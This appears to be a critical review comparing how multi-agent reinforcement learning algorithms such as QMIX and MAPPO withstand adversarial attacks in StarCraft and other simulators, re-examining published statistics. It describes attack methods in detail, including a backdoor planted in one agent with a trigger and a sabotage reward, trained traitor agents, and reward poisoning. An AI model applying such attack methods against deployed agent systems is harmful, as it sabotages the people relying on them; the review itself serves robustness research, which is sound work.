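| None | 11m | 32 (100%) | 32 (100%) |
| False observations | 2s3z | 3 (9.38%) | 21 (65.62%) |
| False observations | 11m | 0 (0%) | 10 (31.25%) |
| Poisoned rewards | 2s3z | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Poisoned rewards | 11m | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Traitor | 2s3z | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Traitor | 11m | 2 (6.25%) | 0 (0%) |

Guo and colleagues write that false observations cut the win rates of QMIX and MAPPO from 100% to below 15%. Their own table contradicts this for MAPPO, which won 65.62% and 31.25% of its games. The difference between the two algorithms under false observations is the largest in the study, but the abstract of the workshop version omits it and concludes more broadly that all state-of-the-art algorithms have low robustness in every respect.

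### False observations

With only 32 games per test, luck could produce some of the gap. But the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true win rates that fit the results reasonably well, do not overlap on either map. On 2s3z, the interval is about 48–80% for MAPPO and 3–24% for QMIX. On 11m, the intervals are 18–49% and 0–11%. If the two teams were equally good under this attack, a split as uneven as the 21 wins to 3 on 2s3z would occur about five times in a million, and one as uneven as the 10 to 0 on 11m about once in 1,200. So the gap is real for the teams that Guo and colleagues tested.

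MAPPO also kept more of its reward than QMIX, but the gap was smaller than the gap in wins. On 2s3z, MAPPO kept 90% of its unattacked reward and QMIX kept 60%. On 11m, the figures were 73% and 49%. Equal armies probably exaggerate the difference in wins, since a team that fights slightly worse than its opponent can lose nearly every game. Under attack on 11m, QMIX killed an average of 5.5 of the 11 enemy Marines but never won.

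In the replays, the attacked agents seemed to be trying to fight normally, but their actions were chaotic and they no longer worked together. Guo and colleagues suggest that when the attack steered agents away from their best action, the agents often took a suboptimal one instead and sometimes still won the game. They suspect that the mixer or the critic used in training explains MAPPO's advantage, but they did not test this.

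MARLSafe's attack formula may be a weaker test of QMIX than of MAPPO. QMIX still lost far more games, so fixing this would presumably widen the gap between them. Gradient masking could also make MAPPO look more robust than it is, in which case a gradient-free attack might narrow the gap. Guo and colleagues tested neither a gradient-free observation attack nor random noise of the same size, and they used only one perturbation budget.

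2s3z also has a weakness as a test of robustness to false observations. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained MAPPO teams whose agents received only their identity number and the current timestep. On 2s3z, these teams did as well as teams with normal observations. SMAC's units always start in the same positions, so a team can win by memorising a sequence of moves. False observations would not affect such a team, even though it had not learned how to handle them.

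MARLSafe's MAPPO team may have relied on its observations less than the QMIX team did. Ellis and colleagues did not train a QMIX team without observations on 2s3z, so their results don't show whether it did. Training both algorithms on randomised starting positions, as in SMACv2, would make memorised moves much less useful.

### One trained team or many?

The confidence intervals cover variation between games played by the same trained teams, but not variation between teams trained from different seeds. Guo and colleagues mention 32 games per test but no training seeds or repeated training runs, so each figure seems to come from a single trained team. Samvelyan and colleagues use five independent training runs and recommend reporting the number of runs.

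Without any attack, Papoudakis and colleagues found that the spread between runs depends heavily on the map. These are the average win rates over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Map | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 94% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 |
| corridor | 53% ± 29 | 68% ± 34 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 43% ± 37 | 41% ± 43 |

With an interval as wide as ±43 points, some runs probably won most of their games while others won few or none. 2s3z is an easy map, so teams trained on it probably differ little in win rate when they aren't attacked. An attack makes the map hard, and teams that win every normal game may have learned quite different habits, some much easier to exploit than others.

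If the win rate under attack varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between one QMIX run and one MAPPO run would have a standard deviation of about 42 points from training alone. Even if the algorithms were equally robust on average, a gap of 56 points, like the one on 2s3z, would then appear about one time in five. If the standard deviation between runs were 10 points, equally robust algorithms would almost never show a gap that large. MARLSafe's results don't show which standard deviation is closer to the truth.

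MAPPO also came out ahead on 11m, which adds a little evidence because those teams were trained separately. But if the algorithms were equally robust, MAPPO would still come out ahead on the second map about half the time. Testing five teams trained with each algorithm on one map would give much stronger evidence. If the algorithms were equally robust, all five MAPPO teams would beat all five QMIX teams only once in 252 tries.

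### The traitor

Guo and colleagues point out that QMIX sometimes won on 11m despite the traitor, and take this as a sign that it resists traitors better than MAPPO. But QMIX won only two of its 32 games, and MAPPO won none of its 32. If the two teams were equally good and won two of the 64 games between them, both wins would go to the same team 49% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.49), so there is no detectable difference.

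MAPPO actually scored higher on the other measures:

| Traitor test | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, average reward | 10.07 | 11.59 |
| 2s3z, enemies killed (of 5) | 1.34 | 2.13 |
| 11m, average reward | 9.88 | 10.53 |
| 11m, enemies killed (of 11) | 4.81 | 6.31 |

QMIX's figures for 11m include its two wins. In the 30 games it lost, it killed about 4.4 Marines per game, two fewer than MAPPO. Guo and colleagues do not report how much reward and kills varied between games, so these differences could be due to chance. Papoudakis and colleagues also caution that higher reward does not always mean a higher win rate. I would not rank the algorithms on this table either.

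The result on 2s3z was almost inevitable. Lin and colleagues' QMIX team already lost almost every game there when one Stalker acted at random, so an agent trained to sabotage the team could hardly lower its win rate further.

Guo and colleagues compare the traitor's team on 11m with teams on the standard map, where they say ten trained Marines beat eleven almost every time. Samvelyan and colleagues measured a 97% win rate for QMIX on that map. The comparison suggests that a traitor does more harm than a missing Marine, but the teams on the standard map had trained to fight outnumbered, while the loyal Marines on 11m had always trained with an eleventh teammate. In the replays, the traitor hid behind its team during the fight, then walked forward and was killed once the others were dead. Guo and colleagues believe that its behaviour also misled its teammates. Replacing the traitor with a Marine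 that stood still would separate the damage caused by misleading teammates from the damage caused by having one fewer fighter.

### Poisoned rewards and the floor

All four poisoned teams lost all their games, in rather different ways:

| Poisoned team | Average reward | Own units lost | Enemies killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 2s3z | 5.32 | 4.41 of 5 | 0.06 of 5 |
| MAPPO, 2s3z | 0.00 | 3.72 of 5 | 0.00 of 5 |
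| QMIX, 11m | 0.00 | 2.09 of 11 | 0.00 of 11 |
| MAPPO, 11m | 5.89 | 11.00 of 11 | 0.16 of 11 |

Guo and colleagues describe poisoned agents as fleeing the enemy until time runs out. This fits QMIX on 11m well, since the team lost only two Marines per game and never hurt an enemy. It does not fit MAPPO on the same map, where the team lost every Marine in every game and still earned 5.89 points. SMAC rewards only damage, kills and victory, so these agents must have shot at the enemy often while killing almost none of them.

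The way the poisoning works may explain both kinds of team. In a game of 60 steps, the attacker reverses the six largest rewards. A team that does a little damage on 30 steps keeps 24 of its rewards, and it learns to avoid kills because the attacker reverses the large rewards they bring. A team that does damage on only five steps has all five rewards reversed, so it does better by never shooting. Early luck in training could push a team towards either habit.

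Guo and colleagues instead argue that the agents flee because reward falls when an agent dies, and the attack leaves this penalty in place. But their unattacked teams on 11m lost two to three Marines per game and still earned the full 20 points, so deaths don't seem to have reduced the reward. The agents may flee just because it is an easy way to avoid doing damage.

Whatever the cause, we can't rank two algorithms from four scores of zero. Statisticians call this a floor effect, where a test is so hard that everyone gets the lowest possible score and any differences between them are hidden. Zero wins in 32 games is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 11%, and a team with a true win rate of 5% would still win none about one time in five. More games would narrow the range but would help little if both true rates are close to zero. We can't rank the algorithms by reward either, because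 QMIX earned more on 2s3z and MAPPO earned more on 11m.

The 32 games in each cell of the table also count as only one trial of the attack, because reward poisoning changes what a team learns. Comparing the algorithms would take several poisoned training runs of each.

The zeros do show that 10% poisoning can ruin either algorithm, which matters to anyone training on rewards that an outsider could tamper with. This is not very surprising, since Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which reversing 5% of rewards wrecked training. A milder attack would compare the algorithms better. A researcher could reverse 1%, 2% and 5% of rewards to find the level at which each algorithm's win rate falls by half. They could also weaken the traitor by letting it control its unit for only part of each game.

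## Do other attacks tried on both families give the same ranking?

MARLSafe's only clear result is that MAPPO did better than QMIX under false observations. Three later studies tested attacks on ordinary teams from both families. One added a traitor to the team, one planted a backdoor in an agent, and one falsified observations without access to the agents' networks. MAPPO did better than value decomposition against the backdoor and in some of the false-observation tests. The traitor study doesn't rank the algorithms. All three studies were designed to show that a new attack works on many algorithms, so they lack some of the controls needed to compare the families.

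### An extra Marine

In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained VDN, QMIX and MAPPO teams of six Marines to beat six enemy Marines. They then froze the teams' policies and added a seventh Marine, the traitor. It couldn't shoot its teammates, but it could bump into them and affect what they saw by moving.

The traitor learns slowly from the negated team reward alone, because it has trouble linking its own movements to the team's later losses. Chen and colleagues therefore add a bonus for pushing the loyal Marines into unfamiliar positions. They use two small networks that take in those positions. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy its outputs. The second network makes large errors on positions it has rarely seen, so its error $U(s)$ measures how unfamiliar a state is. The bonus at each step is

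$$F_t = \gamma\, U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t)$$

If $U$ is set to zero at the end of the episode, the discounted bonuses add up to $-U(s_0)$, whatever the traitor does. So in theory, the bonus can help the traitor learn without changing which policy is best for it.

All three teams won nearly every game before the traitor joined. The CuDA2 traitor lowered their win rates more than traitors that stood still, moved at random, or were trained on the negated reward alone. Chen and colleagues show these results only as curves over five runs and do not rank the algorithms.

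Ranking the algorithms from these curves would be hard anyway, because VDN and QMIX trained for 2.05 million steps and MAPPO for 20.05 million. MAPPO trained longer because it usually needs more games to reach the same level. But a team that keeps playing long after it has learned to win meets more unusual situations, which could help it cope with a stray Marine.

The traitor trains with the same algorithm as its victims, so the traitor in the MAPPO team presumably also had about ten times as many training steps. Longer training could therefore explain either fewer losses for MAPPO, by improving the team, or more losses, by improving the traitor.

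Because each traitor was trained with its victim's algorithm, the teams also faced different kinds of attacker. With only one traitor, VDN's sum has a single term, so VDN becomes ordinary Q-learning, and QMIX's mixer only rescales one value. The VDN and QMIX teams therefore faced traitors trained by something close to Q-learning, while the MAPPO team faced one trained by PPO.

Five runs are better than the single run MARLSafe seems to have used, but Chen and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new team for each run or only a new traitor against the same team. If they trained only a new traitor, the spread between runs does not measure how much teams trained with the same algorithm differ.

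Adding a traitor is a gentler test than turning a team member. When MARLSafe turned a Stalker on 2s3z, only four loyal units faced the five enemies. In CuDA2, six loyal Marines face six enemies, as in training, and the extra Marine may help them by drawing enemy fire. CuDA2's teams are therefore less likely to all fall to zero, as MARLSafe's did on 2s3z. CuDA2 also tests a traitor that stands still as a control, which MARLSafe does not.

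But the loyal Marines had never trained with a sixth teammate. A SMAC agent's network has a fixed number of inputs, including a group for each teammate, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how a network trained with five teammates takes in another. If the loyal Marines can't see the traitor, it can only get in their way. If they can see it, the test partly measures how each network handles an unfamiliar input, and a team might do badly even if the traitor were harmless.

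Chen and colleagues also tested two and three traitors, but only against QMIX, and the extra traitors did more damage. In these tests, the CuDA2 traitors bumped into their teammates at the start and then moved back and forth at the edge of their sight. The curiosity bonus made the most difference with two or more traitors, so the comparison across algorithms, which used one traitor, tested the attack in its weakest form.

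### A planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into an agent. The agent plays normally until it observes a particular signal, called the trigger, and then starts to sabotage the team. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, planted a backdoor in one agent of VDN, QMIX and MAPPO teams. The agents' networks had the same structure under all three algorithms, which removes one possible source of differences. The attack works as follows:

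1. Train a team normally, then freeze every agent except one.
2. Retrain that agent. In 2% or 5% of the training games, depending on the map, an enemy unit near it performs the trigger, a short sequence of movements at set distances from the agent.
3. For 20 or 40 steps after the trigger, reward the agent for harming its team. At all other times, give it the normal reward.

The reward for harming the team has two parts:

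$$r = (1-\lambda)\, r_{fail} + \lambda\, r_{change}$$

The first term, $r_{fail}$, rises as the teammates' observations get closer to those recorded just after the worst moment in earlier games. The second term, $r_{change}$, counts how many teammates change their next action because of what the agent did. To count them, the attacker runs one step with the agent's normal action, rewinds the simulator, and runs the step again with the harmful action. Fang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

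BLAST requires access to training, but it has more in common with a traitor than with reward poisoning. On the map 8m, with eight Marines on each side, seven of the eight networks are exactly what normal training produced. When the trigger appears, those seven agents have to cope with a saboteur for 20 steps. These are the teams' win rates:

| Map | Algorithm | Original team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, with trigger |
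|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that MAPPO is "a bit more robust" against their attack. With the trigger, its win rate on each map was 12 to 14 percentage points higher than the better of VDN and QMIX. It also kept more of its reward. The original teams' win rates were within three points of each other on every map, so MAPPO leads whether measured by the absolute drop or the share retained. VDN and QMIX swapped places between 8m and 2s3z, so neither ranks clearly above the other.

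Fang and colleagues do not report how many games they played or how many times they repeated the retraining. If each figure came from 32 games, as in MARLSafe, then MAPPO's 18.4% on 8m would be about six wins and QMIX's 4.6% one or two, a difference that could easily be luck. The agreement between maps is stronger evidence, because if all three algorithms were equally robust, MAPPO would come first on all three maps about one time in 27.

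A more serious problem is that the backdoor may have worked less well in the MAPPO agent. The retraining had two goals, normal play without the trigger and sabotage with it, and MAPPO did worse on both. Without the trigger, the MAPPO teams lost 3 to 7 points of their original win rate, compared with about 3 for QMIX and 2 for VDN. Having teammates that cope better with a saboteur would not explain why the MAPPO agent played worse without the trigger.

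One possible reason why the retraining might suit MAPPO less is that MAPPO is designed to learn from its latest batch, while VDN and QMIX learn from stored episodes. Fang and colleagues describe one procedure for all three algorithms, which stores up to 5,000 normal and 5,000 poisoned episodes and learns from random samples of them. If the MAPPO agent did learn from old episodes, the retraining used MAPPO in a way it was not designed for.

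The other possible reason is that $r_{change}$ is noisy for MAPPO. Suppose each MAPPO teammate samples between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Two samples from the same teammate will then differ 18% of the time, even if the saboteur did nothing. Seven teammates would produce about 1.3 false "changes" per step on average. VDN and QMIX teammates that act greedily produce none.

Fang and colleagues' tests of the reward suggest how much this could matter. When they removed $r_{change}$, the VDN team on 8m won about 15% of triggered games instead of 3%, which is close to the MAPPO team's 18%. This could be a coincidence, but MAPPO's higher win rate might also come from a saboteur that learned nothing useful from $r_{change}$, rather than from more robust teammates. When they used $r_{change}$ alone, the attack hardly worked, and the VDN team still won about 80% of its games.

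A researcher could test this explanation by putting the same saboteurs in all three teams. The networks have the same structure, so the saboteur trained in the VDN team could play in the MAPPO team, and vice versa. If MAPPO's teammates still won more games whichever saboteur they had, the advantage would come from the teammates rather than the saboteur.

Fang and colleagues also tested the attack on Pursuit, a game in which eight agents try to surround ten evaders, but they show results only for VDN and QMIX. The backdoor was hard to detect in either family. BIRD, a method for finding backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, missed it in seven of the nine combinations of map and algorithm, and found it in one VDN team and one MAPPO team.

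Fang and colleagues compare BLAST's design with those of two other backdoor attacks on cooperative teams, MARNet and One4All, but they did not run MARNet or One4All on their own VDN, QMIX and MAPPO teams. MARNet plants its backdoor in every agent, so there are no clean teammates whose reaction could be measured. According to *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against backdoors, One4All poisons the team through a single agent's observations or rewards.

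### False observations without the network

Gradient attacks on QMIX and MAPPO are hard to make equivalent because the two algorithms' networks have outputs that mean different things. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) avoids this problem with an attack that doesn't use the victims' networks. The attacker can read and change every agent's observations after training but can't see the agents' actions, rewards or parameters.

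The Misalign attack is meant to make the agents disagree about what is happening. In StarCraft, a team kills enemies faster if everyone shoots the weakest one. If false health readings make each agent see a different enemy as the weakest, the agents spread their fire and kill more slowly.

The attacker first records the team's observations for 5,000 steps and trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from its teammates' observations $o_{-i}$. It then searches for changes $\delta$, with no entry larger than $\varepsilon$, that make the predictions as wrong as possible:

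$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\lVert f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i}) - (o_i+\delta_i)\big\rVert^2$$

The search takes ten small gradient steps at each timestep of the game. The gradients come from $f$, so gradient masking in the victim can't weaken the attack, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a softmax temperature for QMIX. The attack's effect can still depend on how the team plays. Agents that stay close together see many of the same things, which makes their observations easier to predict and may help the attacker.

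Andam and colleagues ran most of their tests on MAPPO, in 22 tasks, and used QMIX for a smaller comparison. The results depended on the type of task:

- **Level-Based Foraging**, where agents collect food on a grid. The attack affected QMIX and MAPPO almost equally.
- **StarCraft.** The attack tended to harm QMIX more than MAPPO at larger budgets.
- **Multi-Robot Warehouse**, where robots fetch shelves. QMIX never learned the task, so there was nothing to compare.

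They give the QMIX results as curves of average reward over 50 episodes, without exact figures for the gap. They also do not say how many teams they trained with each algorithm, so the StarCraft result may have the same weakness as MARLSafe's.

The budgets in StarCraft ranged from 0.03 to 0.2. MARLSafe found a wide gap at a budget of only 0.05, while here the gap appears mainly at larger budgets. The two results are compatible because MARLSafe's attacker used the victims' own gradients and could probably do more harm with the same budget.

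The training was fairer to QMIX than in CuDA2. QMIX trained for 20.05 million steps in StarCraft, ten times as many as in CuDA2, so a short training run can't explain why it did worse. But Andam and colleagues used different settings for MAPPO on different StarCraft maps and a single set for QMIX on all maps, so some of MAPPO's advantage could come from this extra tuning. In the foraging tasks, half of the MAPPO teams had no memory of earlier observations, while all the QMIX teams did, yet the two algorithms got nearly the same results.

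Andam and colleagues also designed an attack that would make an even better comparison. Their Hadamard attack adds a fixed pattern of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ to each agent's observation, and it chooses the patterns so that any two agents' changes are at right angles to each other. With four agents and four observed features, for example, the signs could be:

| Agent | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
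|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | + | − |
| 3 | + | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + |

This attacker doesn't need to read any observations, so it could add the same patterns to a QMIX team and a MAPPO team. But Andam and colleagues report results for this attack only on MAPPO.

### Attacks on a single family

Many other attack papers can't be used to rank the two families because the ordinary teams they attack all come from one family. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained its ordinary teams with QMIX in eight tasks. Falsifying the observations of one agent at a time cut the win rate on 8m from 100% to 0%. The paper did not try the attack on MAPPO, which might have done just as badly. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu,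 Yan and Liu, 2024) tested an earlier version of BLAST on only VDN and QMIX.

Lin and colleagues in 2020 and Guo and colleagues in 2023 attacked only QMIX, a value decomposition algorithm. Such studies can make value decomposition look worse than it is. A count of published cases of teams collapsing under attack would include many for QMIX, partly because researchers attack it so often.

Some of these methods would be easy to try on both families. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) presents an attack on the agents whose actions matter most at a given moment, and explains it in terms of VDN and QMIX. The attacker watches the trained team play, with some random actions mixed in, and learns its own estimate of the team value. It then searches for the few agents and actions that would lower this value the most, and falsifies those agents' observations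 to make them take those actions.

The attacker trains its own value network, so it doesn't need QMIX's mixer or MAPPO's critic. It would therefore have the same kind of guide for choosing harmful actions against either team.

### The results side by side

The table includes MARLSafe's three attacks and the later studies. Andam and colleagues classify CuDA2 as a training-time attack, but its traitor trains against teams that have already finished learning, so it belongs with the test-time attacks.

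| Study | Attack | When | Less damaged | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLSafe | False observations, StarCraft | Test | MAPPO | 56 and 31 points of win rate over QMIX |
| MARLSafe | Poisoned rewards, StarCraft | Training | No ranking | All teams at 0% |
| MARLSafe | Traitor, StarCraft | Test | No ranking | No detectable difference |
| Chen and colleagues (CuDA2) | Added traitor, StarCraft | Test | Not reported | Not reported |
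| Fang and colleagues (BLAST) | Backdoor in one agent, StarCraft | Planted in training, triggered at test | MAPPO | 12 to 14 points of win rate over the better of VDN and QMIX |
| Andam and colleagues | Misalign, foraging | Test | Nearly equal | Not reported |
| Andam and colleagues | Misalign, StarCraft | Test | MAPPO, at larger budgets | Not reported |

Policy gradients rank as more robust in three of the seven entries and value decomposition in none. The other four entries give no ranking. The margins can't be averaged, because win rate lost to false observations isn't comparable to win rate lost to a saboteur.

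The three results could also agree by chance. If the families were equally robust, three independent comparisons would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. All three results come from StarCraft, and the only other game with a usable comparison showed almost no difference between the families. MAPPO is the only policy gradient method in the table, so the results may not apply to HAPPO or MADDPG.

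## Does the choice of algorithm matter more than its settings?

MAPPO's lead in these comparisons could come from the algorithm itself or from the settings that the researchers chose for each algorithm. A much larger study, published by Li and colleagues at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, is relevant to both possibilities because it compares MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG under 13 kinds of disturbance and varies 15 settings.

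The study includes no value decomposition method, so it can't rank that family against policy gradient methods. It shows that policy gradient methods differ in which disturbances hurt their performance, and that changing one setting can matter as much as changing the algorithm. Li and colleagues list the lack of value decomposition methods as a limitation and explain that many of their tasks need continuous actions, which VDN and QMIX can't produce in their standard form. But their three traffic tasks use discrete actions, so they could have tested QMIX on those.

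### Tasks and disturbances

The 18 tasks come from four simulators:

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents do | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands push, stack, turn or throw objects | about 80 |
| Quadrotors | 6 | Small drones fly to targets, in some tasks among obstacles | about 1,600 |
| Traffic | 3 | Traffic lights on a 5×5 grid, or cars following a leader | about 1,000 |
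| Voltage control | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters keep a power grid within safe limits | about 200 |

Li and colleagues call these environments real-world because the simulators model real robots or draw on real data. The description fits the traffic tasks least well. They kept a synthetic grid and two car-following tasks but dropped the only task based on an actual city, Monaco, because its junctions have different observations and actions.

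Six of the disturbances falsify observations, six interfere with actions, and one changes the environment. The observation disturbances are random noise, a greedy attack and a learned attack. Each targets either all agents with a budget of 0.1 or a single agent with a budget of 0.2. The action disturbances follow the same pattern, with random, greedy and learned bad policies.

Li and colleagues trained every team without disturbances, then fixed its policy and ran 27 evaluations: one without disturbances, 13 for robustness, and 13 for resilience, which is how well a team recovers after a disturbance stops. They trained each configuration with five seeds, whereas MARLSafe seems to have used one.

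### Where the figure of 82,620 comes from

Li and colleagues report 82,620 experiments, which they calculate as

$$5 \text{ seeds} \times 27 \text{ evaluations} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 34 \text{ configurations} = 82{,}620$$

The product is correct, but it has no factor for the three algorithms. Li and colleagues' conference slides list all three algorithms and repeat the same multiplication.

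The paper doesn't explain the 34 configurations either. Li and colleagues start from a default and change one setting at a time. Their list of settings gives 28 alternatives to the default, so there should be 29 configurations. The only way to reach 34 seems to be to count the settings that MAPPO and HAPPO have in common once for each algorithm:

| Configurations | Number |
|---|---|
| Default | 1 |
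| Alternatives for the ten general settings | 17 |
| Alternatives for MADDPG's own two settings | 6 |
| Alternatives for three PPO settings, in MAPPO | 5 |
| Alternatives for the same three settings, in HAPPO | 5 |
| Total | 34 |

This count treats MAPPO and HAPPO separately for their own settings, but doesn't treat the three algorithms separately for the default and general settings. Counting each algorithm separately throughout gives 24 configurations for MADDPG, 23 for MAPPO and 22 for HAPPO, which can't share one network among its agents. That makes 69 configurations and 167,670 evaluations. If Li and colleagues ran every setting on every algorithm, as their statistical tests suggest, the published figure is probably too low.

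An "experiment" here is one evaluation, not one training run. By the fuller count, Li and colleagues trained about 5,900 teams. The whole study took around 230,000 hours of graphics card time, equivalent to 26 years on a single card.

### Differences between the three algorithms

Li and colleagues found no significant difference between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO in overall robustness or resilience. But MADDPG did better when the disturbance affected actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better when it affected observations. They attribute this to differences in how the algorithms train.

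The algorithms may still differ in robustness even though there is no overall difference, because an average over 13 disturbances depends on which disturbances the researcher picked. Six of these affect observations and six affect actions, so an algorithm's advantage on one type can cancel out its disadvantage on the other. With ten observation attacks and two action attacks, MAPPO and HAPPO might have been the most robust on average.

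The two differences are hard to judge because Li and colleagues report no significance test for either. The clearest sign of MADDPG's strength is indirect. Its results against attacks on a single agent were so far from the rest that they hid the linear trend the researchers were looking for across the action disturbances. MADDPG's advantage may therefore come mostly from coping with one misbehaving agent.

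The greedy action attack also differs between the algorithms, since it uses the critic to choose actions against MADDPG but picks the least probable action against MAPPO and HAPPO. For a continuous control, the least probable action is the one furthest from what the agent would normally do, such as full power in the wrong direction. This could do more harm than the action found by searching MADDPG's critic. The random and learned attacks don't differ in this way, so separate results for them would show whether MADDPG's advantage depends on the greedy attack.

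Even with these doubts, the results are a reason not to treat policy gradient methods as one group. MAPPO's advantage over QMIX under false observations in StarCraft is not evidence that MADDPG would share it. MADDPG might do better than MAPPO against a traitor and worse against false observations.

### Clean performance as a guide to robustness

Separate robustness tests would be of little use if the best team without an attack were also the best under attack. Li and colleagues checked this with the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 when two scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. To combine tasks with different rewards, they first converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below its task's average.

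Clean performance predicted robustness well under mild disturbances and badly under severe ones. The more a disturbance reduced performance, the weaker the correlation with clean performance became. This relationship between the size of the drop and the weakness of the correlation was strong and linear ($r = 0.85$ for robustness and $0.76$ for resilience, both with $p < 0.001$). The size of the drop accounts for about 72% of the variation in how well clean performance predicts robustness ($0.85^2 \approx 0.72$).

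Some of this pattern is unavoidable. With no disturbance, the clean score and the "attacked" score are the same quantity, so their correlation is close to 1. With a disturbance strong enough to ruin every team, all the attacked scores are close to the floor and can't correlate with anything, as with MARLSafe's poisoned teams, which all won 0% of their games. Any sensible set of disturbances would produce some trend between these extremes.

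The trend was less clear within particular types of disturbance. For actions, the correlation was only 0.37 ($p = 0.19$), but it rose to 0.69 for robustness and 0.91 for resilience after Li and colleagues removed the MADDPG results that didn't fit. For the environment, the correlation was 0.99 for robustness but not statistically significant. There was only one environment disturbance, so the correlation was probably based on just three points, one for each algorithm, and with so few points even a correlation of 0.99 can arise by chance.

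Li and colleagues recommend improving clean performance when the expected disturbances are small, and using dedicated methods when they are large. The advice for small disturbances seems safe. The recommendation also means that equal clean scores are weak evidence of how algorithms compare under severe attacks. For example, MARLSafe's QMIX and MAPPO teams scored almost the same on 2s3z until they received false observations.

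### Does robustness carry over from one disturbance to another?

Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between teams' scores for every pair of the 13 disturbances to check whether teams that resist one disturbance also resist another. Correlations were lower between disturbances to different channels, such as observations and actions, than between disturbances to the same channel. They were also lower between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents.

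Li and colleagues tested both differences with a one-way analysis of variance, or ANOVA. This test groups the values and calculates $F$, the variation between the groups' averages divided by the variation inside the groups. If the groups differ only by chance, $F$ is usually near 1. For channels and robustness, they report $F(2, 153) = 9.53$. The numbers in brackets depend on the number of groups and values, and imply three groups and 156 values in total.

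But 13 disturbances form only 78 different pairs. Each pair seems to have entered the test twice, once as "noise and traitor" and once as "traitor and noise", so to speak. This makes the evidence look about twice as strong as it is. The last two columns show roughly what remains if each value counts once:

| Comparison | Measure | Published $F$ | Corrected $F$ | Corrected $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
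| Between channels | Robustness | 9.53 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| Between channels | Resilience | 14.51 | 7.1 | 0.001 |
| One agent or all | Robustness | 4.36 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| One agent or all | Resilience | 7.00 | 3.5 | 0.07 |

After the correction, the result for channels is still significant at the usual 5% level, but the result for one agent against all agents no longer is. That test may also exaggerate the difference. It used 144 values, which would fit a full 12-by-12 table of the observation and action disturbances, and such a table includes each disturbance's correlation with itself, which is always 1.

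The comparison between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents also has a design problem, because Li and colleagues gave the single-agent attacks twice the budget. If a team copes with small errors in every agent but fails under large errors in one, the cause might be the size of the errors rather than the number of agents affected. Testing both kinds of attack at both budgets would separate the two explanations.

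Li and colleagues found lower correlations between channels than within them. They call the channels "uncorrelated", which is too strong because the lower correlations can still be well above zero. Part of the gap may also come from pooling results across algorithms. MADDPG did relatively well under action disturbances and relatively badly under observation disturbances, which lowers the correlation between the two in the pooled results. Repeating the analysis within each algorithm would show how much of the gap remains.

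The finding still fits earlier experience with teams trained to be robust. Li and colleagues note that EIR-MAPPO, a version of MAPPO trained against bad actions, remains vulnerable to false observations. They add that M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG trained against small disturbances to all agents, fails when a single agent suffers a large one.

This means algorithms need a separate ranking for each channel, and it limits what we can conclude from the StarCraft results. MAPPO had a clear advantage under false observations in MARLSafe, but that gives little reason to expect the same advantage against traitors. MAPPO also led in BLAST, the backdoor study, but that doesn't confirm the MARLSafe result, because a saboteur inside the team is a different kind of disturbance.

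### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

Most studies in this field measure only robustness, or use "resilience" as another word for it. Written out for a disturbance $u$ and a fixed policy $\pi$, Li and colleagues' two scores are

$$J^{robust}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

$$J^{resilience}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

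Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of ordinary starting states, and $\rho_u$ is the distribution of the states $s_u$ that the disturbance has left behind at time $t_u$. A power grid is robust if it keeps its voltage steady despite faulty sensors, and resilient if it returns to normal after an earthquake.

Two cases with a pair of quadrotors show that a team can have one property without the other. In the first, the team was resilient but not robust. Each drone had its own target, and a greedy attack falsified both drones' observations. During the attack, the drones reached the right area but kept drifting off their targets. When they started from the state the attack had left behind, with correct observations, they flew to their targets without trouble.

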